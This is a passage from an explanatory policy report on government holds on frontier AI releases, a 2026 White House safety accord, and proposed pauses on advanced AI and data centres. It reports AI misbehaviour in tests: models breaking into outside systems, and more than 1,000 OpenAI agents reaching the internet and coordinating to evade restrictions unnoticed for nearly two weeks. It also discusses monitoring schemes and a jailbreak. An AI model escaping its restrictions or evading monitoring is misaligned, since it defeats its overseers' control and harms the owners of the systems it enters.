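Outsiders also can't tell whether the framework applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A check before release matters more for these models because nobody can recall one that people have already copied to their own machines. The government could get Fable switched off because customers reached it through servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control.

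If a framework is secret, companies outside it cannot work out what conditions would end a hold. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, published its conditions for ChatGPT's return within two weeks of blocking it.

### Is this a licensing system?

Critics on the left and right say the American government now licenses AI models without admitting it. The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Fable were an implicit threat to every other developer, so none can freely refuse a "voluntary" review. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, makes a similar case and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for the "opaque, almost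 vibes-based system". Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

Critics mainly worry about abuse. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including over its models' output. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. The Defense Department had already named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That makes retaliation hard to rule out as a motive for the June directive, though the Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate.

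The administration says no company needs its permission. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the White House repeated the point when OpenAI's limit ended. But Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, thinks the administration is trying to reconcile its opposition to regulation with security risks it knows it can't ignore.

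The critics are right about Fable, since Anthropic was under a legal order that it needed the government to lift. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. Neither hold amounted to a de facto moratorium, because both companies got an answer within three weeks.

### The legal basis

The executive order's disclaimer states only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers, so the Commerce Department could use export controls ten days later without contradicting the order.

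Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that the president could not have created a mandatory licence by order without an existing or new statute to authorise it, and that courts would quickly have blocked a permit system that lacked one. The Commerce Department does have a statute for exports, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it normally relies on to require licences for sending sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic's statement mentions only unnamed "national security authorities". Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

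Export law may not reach this far. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's staff. But Fable's users never received the model. They sent it questions over the internet, and the Commerce Department has advised since 2009 that providing computing power this way is not in itself an export. Free speech is another possible objection. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption code violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew that opinion before a rehearing, so it isn't binding.

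Testing these doubts in court would be difficult. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and the usual lawsuits over arbitrary or delayed decisions. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but it would be suing an agency it needed to persuade. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this.

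### Releases since the summer

In late summer OpenAI voluntarily delayed GPT-6 Astra. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level in its safety framework (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), which means it could hack many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI spent several weeks building guardrails, then on September 3 opened the model to a limited number of customers in its cybersecurity programme, with plans to add ChatGPT users within days (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*).

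| Model | Period held back | Who decided | Concern | Publicly known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 | Commerce Department, by directive | A jailbreak that Amazon found | New classifier |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9, except for about 20 partners | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Foreign use of its ability to find software flaws | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Several weeks before September 3 | OpenAI | Ability to hack well-protected systems unaided | New guardrails |

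Later in September, OpenAI pulled the planned release of another model over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users but made organisations apply for access to Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Government testers may have examined any of these models first, but a review under a secret framework can easily stay secret.

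The public record suggests that the June holds did not become a lasting halt. They may have encouraged companies to release their most dangerous capabilities in stages, although Anthropic was already doing this with Mythos before the government stepped in.

### The White House accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. A review before public release would not necessarily have prevented this, because the developers were still evaluating the models when it happened. On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

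The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to adopt four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and after release, partly to make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

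Unlike the executive order, the accord covers what happens inside a laboratory before release is considered. It also covers biological and chemical risks, which the order's threshold leaves out. But it creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding". It doesn't specify when the government may hold a model back or what a company must show to get it released.

Self-policing also depends on managers acting on what their staff tell them. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The independent auditor could help if it has enough access and the board listens to it.

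The accord does not rule out turning its measures into law. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

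## What would a ban on advanced AI until rules exist do?

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, six days before the AI companies signed the White House accord. The bill proposed a legal halt, while the accord relied on voluntary promises. Other lawmakers have proposed narrower halts on untested models, data centres and toys. One of these, California's pause on AI toys, has become law.

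### A pause until a new department has rules

The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and advanced AI conditionally. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". Advanced AI means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Work on these systems would stop at once and could resume when a new federal regulator was "up and running" and had "established clear rules and model review processes". Stan describes the first condition as the new Department of Artificial Intelligence being fully staffed.

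Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies that broke it would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

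The permanent ban might cover systems that people already use. Sanders announced the bill on September 3, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches human reasoning. If so, Astra would come close to the sponsors' definition of superintelligence, and the new department would supervise the "destruction" of any superintelligence. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive humans, something ordinary chatbots can already do.

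The threshold for the conditional ban is also low. By common estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The pause would therefore stop work on successors to nearly all the leading models, though Casar said it would not cover all AI.

The developers could do little to end the pause. Congress would have to fund the department, the president would have to nominate someone to lead it, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee. Few government departments are ever literally "fully staffed." For comparison, Congress created the federal consumer finance agency in July 2010, and it opened a year later. It issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013 under a hammer, a provision that imposes a default if an agency misses its deadline. The Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. The sponsors' summary mentions no deadline or hammer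 for the AI department. If the department also took a year to open, and its rules took the four years that GAO found typical, the pause would last about five years.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press article *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 if it hasn't passed by then.

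### Testing as the price of release

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a narrower bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme. Participants would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

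Developers would have much more control over whether they meet this condition, because they would have to take part in the tests but not pass them. The programme would give each company a report on the risks found in testing, and the company could then release the model regardless of the results. The programme's main purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing, and then update the recommendation every year.

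The bill gives the department 90 days to set up the programme but doesn't cover what happens if it takes longer. Developers must take part to release an advanced model, so on a literal reading nobody could release one until the programme opened. The programme also expires after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the ban on deploying without taking part has no expiry date, so the same problem could arise then. A court would probably avoid such a harsh reading, but a company risking $1 million a day would want to know how it would rule before releasing a model.

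Hawley's bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced. By June 2026 it had not had a floor debate, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The idea has some wider Republican support, since a December 2025 outline from Senator Blackburn's office included an Energy Department programme of the same name. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a weaker bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported.

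### Data centres

In March 2026 Sanders had tried to halt work on AI data centres. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), building or upgrading them "may not commence or proceed until" Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions. The laws would have to require the government to approve AI products before release and make sure they were safe and effective. They would also have to prevent job losses due to AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would have to stop new data centres from raising anyone's electricity bill, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and allow local communities to reject them. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

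This list has little legal effect but works as a bargaining position. Congress could lift the moratorium at any time without passing any of the other laws, and if it passed all of them but did not expressly end the moratorium, the moratorium would continue. The sponsors wanted to buy time for strong federal guardrails, Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill in June. By that month, the Senate version had made no progress since its introduction, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

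New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order on July 14, 2026, which pauses certain environmental permits for sites above 50 megawatts while a state department studies the effects. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, calls the order the first statewide moratorium. In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and late October, according to *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026).

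American voters favoured tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided in 2026 by November 4 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). On November 10, Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers", though nobody had applied to build one there. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 30, 2027. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause.

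Local moratoria on data centres have hardly slowed construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of the projects affected by these moratoria. The affected areas had about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres, and the firm expected delays to only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts nationwide in 2027. Most moratoria did not cover the project's site or the particular permit it needed, or came at the wrong time to delay it. The count left out a separate pause by a Texas state agency, so the full effect is larger. Developers can also build elsewhere. Tilton's *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (2026) reports that most local bans are in metropolitan areas, while more new facilities are going to rural ones.

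A lawsuit can quickly end a badly drafted pause. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its data centre moratorium two weeks after adopting it, when a developer sued for $100 million and argued that Texas counties lack zoning powers. The developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. WilmerHale notes that many other pauses end because the local government has adopted permanent rules on matters such as noise and water. As in Cambridge in 1976, the council that imposed the pause can also write the rules and end it. A city can measure the noise of a data centre somewhere else without operating one itself.

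### Toys, and two proposals to ban superintelligence

California's pause on AI toys is more like a sunset clause than a ban that lasts until rules exist. The version of Senate Bill 867 before the Assembly in August 2026 would have banned sales of toys with companion chatbots until 2031, and it defined toys as products for children under 18. According to Belsky (2026), in *When a toy becomes a friend*, the law that passed covers children under 16.

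*Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) argues against the bill. Hinduja, who studies young people and technology, says researchers in his field know very little about AI toys and that a sales ban would help guarantee they know as little in 2031. His main example is Kumma, a teddy bear that told testers where to find knives and matches and drifted into sexually explicit conversation. Its maker withdrew it and ran a safety audit after the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published the test results.

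The Kumma case only partly supports Hinduja. Adult testers found the fault by talking to the toy for a long time, and a laboratory could do the same before any toy is sold. But nobody can learn in a laboratory how years with a talking toy affect a child's friendships. A ban that covered only sales would still let researchers run supervised studies, if someone paid for them.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on September 8, 2026. It would prohibit developing superintelligence, restrict its precursors and commit Britain to seeking an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The bill lacks government support, and such bills rarely become law but are often used to draw attention to an issue.

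A public statement in October 2025, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, asked governments for a similar ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. The scientific condition is narrower than the "broad societal consensus" that gene-editing scientists asked for in 2015, and a survey of AI researchers could test it. But nobody has said how many researchers would have to agree, or whether those working for AI companies would count. Public support would be easier to measure if a government held a vote, as the data centre ballots show.

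| Proposal | Status | What would lift the ban | Who controls that | If they are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (pause on advanced AI) | Introduced September 2026 | A staffed department with rules and reviews | Congress, the president and the department | The pause continues |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | In a Senate committee as of June 2026 | The developer joins a testing programme | The Energy Department, then the developer | Unclear |
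| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | In a Senate committee as of June 2026 | New laws, one of them ending the moratorium | Congress | The moratorium continues |
| New York's data centre order | In force since July 2026 | One year passes | The governor | The pause lapses unless extended |
| California's AI toy law | Passed | A set date (2031 in the August version) | The legislature | Sales resume |
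| Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Due to be presented September 2026 | No exit reported | Parliament | Not applicable |
| October 2025 statement | No legal force | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody | The ban would continue |

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Hawley's bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could use an unreleased model to write software or design its next model. An AI company can gain a great deal this way, whereas a drone company gains little from a drone it can't fly for customers.

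In July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a test and coordinated to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Senator Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A ban on deployment would not have covered that test. The Sanders and Casar bill would apply to work inside companies, but inspectors would have to know about that work. They could find a large training run because it needs a large data centre. Improvements to an existing model can take much less computing and would be harder to detect.

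Anthropic could switch off Fable, but a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. Hawley's bill counts publishing an open-source model as deployment, so the developer would have to join the testing programme first. But an American law would not affect foreign models that people can already download. People had to hide their location to get around Italy's block on ChatGPT, whereas an American who lost access to a domestic model could run a Chinese one on their own computer and leave hardly any trace.

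Chinese developers are only months behind the leading American ones. If an American pause lasted five years and nothing else changed, foreign companies would probably have the most advanced models for most of that time. They might progress more slowly without American models and research to learn from, and they depend partly on American chip designs. The data centre bill would further limit their access to chips by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. But those countries would include allies, and the ban would give every country it covered a strong reason to develop its own chips.

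The technology would also keep changing while officials wrote the rules. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later. At that pace, a four-year rulemaking would span nine or ten versions. The legal research institute LawAI warned in comments on a draft Californian report that thresholds based on computing power could become obsolete as hardware and algorithms improve.

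Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train when a pause begins would take about 1.6 × 10²³ four years later. A company could then legally train a model as capable as those the pause was meant to stop. A long pause would probably slow this progress, because fewer people would work on the largest models, but research on small models would continue.

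Some feared harms can't be undone, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that people could no longer shut down. This gives waiting the extra value that Arrow and Fisher described, provided people learn something in the meantime. The Sanders and Casar pause would probably allow some learning, because researchers could keep testing existing models while development of advanced systems stopped. Gene-therapy researchers did something similar during a halt in 2003, when they examined patients they had already treated. But existing models can't reveal everything about more capable ones, and the most dangerous abilities may appear only in those.

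### What researchers say about approving frontier models

Scholars who study approval systems for AI mostly want permission to depend on tests of a particular model, and they pay little attention to blanket pauses. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for licensing advanced AI, would require approval only for the largest projects, once before large-scale training and again before deployment. The regulator would keep monitoring the model after release. The first approval addresses the problem of internal use, because a company would need permission before the model existed.

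*Certified Safe* also identifies five difficulties. Companies might deploy models without permission, and regulators would have to define when a model is ready. They would also need reliable experiments, a way to let safe models skip the process, and procedures that don't create too much bureaucracy. A blanket ban would postpone most of these problems, but the agency would still have to solve them before it could approve anything.

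In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who studied the FDA's target dates, argue that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI. A pill has a fixed formula, but a model changes with updates, instructions and the software around it, so regulators would struggle to define what they had approved. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some possible harms, and a danger can spread from one model to others. Several companies may also share responsibility for one product. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning first from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

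This is a reason to develop testing before relying on approval, and Hawley's programme would do roughly that. It is a weaker argument against a pause, because someone who thinks nobody can estimate the odds of catastrophe may want to stop development until somebody can.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, treats licensing as one option for the most dangerous models. They thought it too burdensome for the AI systems of 2023 but accepted that it could be justified if models began to pose severe risks to public safety. Models have since broken into outside companies' systems during tests, so the paper's main objection to licensing is now much weaker. Its concern about regulators who lack expertise still applies, as the confusion over the June holds showed.

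### The case for stopping first

Some supporters would not mind if the pause never ended, because they think superintelligence could kill or disempower everyone and that nobody knows how to control it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". On this view, a department that took ten years to write its rules would do no great harm. The delay condition supports this reasoning if the possible loss is large enough and waiting lowers the risk.

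A conditional ban also puts the burden of getting rules in place on the developers. In the drone case, the FAA could delay because photographers had little power to hurry it. AI companies are among the richest in the world, and if they couldn't train new models, they would press Congress to fund the department and confirm its leader. They would also have a strong reason to help write workable tests, which they can put off under a voluntary system while they keep building.

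A law would also bind every American company at once. Sanders' office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models. The office says none has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, which is too harsh, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed or restricted releases over safety concerns. But those measures affected who could use a finished model, and a company that stopped training on its own would fall behind its competitors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the bill because superintelligence could go either "extremely right or extremely wrong".

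Foreign competition is the hardest objection for supporters to answer. The findings in the data centre bill quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as willing to support a pause if other countries and companies joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Supporters could argue that an American pause would make an offer to China more credible. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the new department work with the State Department on a treaty, but it would start the American pause without waiting for one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose pausing before there is a treaty.

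### The case against

If China did not join, a pause would stop only the developers that American officials can inspect. That could reduce the risk from American models while increasing the risk from models built elsewhere. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, seems unlikely to negotiate a treaty like the one the bill seeks. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

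The pause would also deprive people of the benefits of better models while it lasted. Casar himself said he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. Existing models could still contribute to these, but each extra year would harm patients who might have benefited from better ones, much as in the dispute over the drug lag.

Another objection is that a conditional ban lets legislators avoid saying whether they want the technology at all. Some would vote for it as a pause of a year or two, and others in the hope that it never ended. If the aim is an indefinite stall, Congress could prohibit advanced AI outright, as the bill already does for superintelligence, and defend that choice. Researchers would have little reason to work towards an exit condition that its drafters don't expect anyone to meet.

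Even people worried about superintelligence disagree about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". His group wants an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

The pause would also depend heavily on who was president. A president who opposed AI could extend it for years by never nominating a secretary for the new department. One who favoured AI could open the department quickly with loose rules, or end the pause before any rules existed by telling prosecutors to ignore violations.
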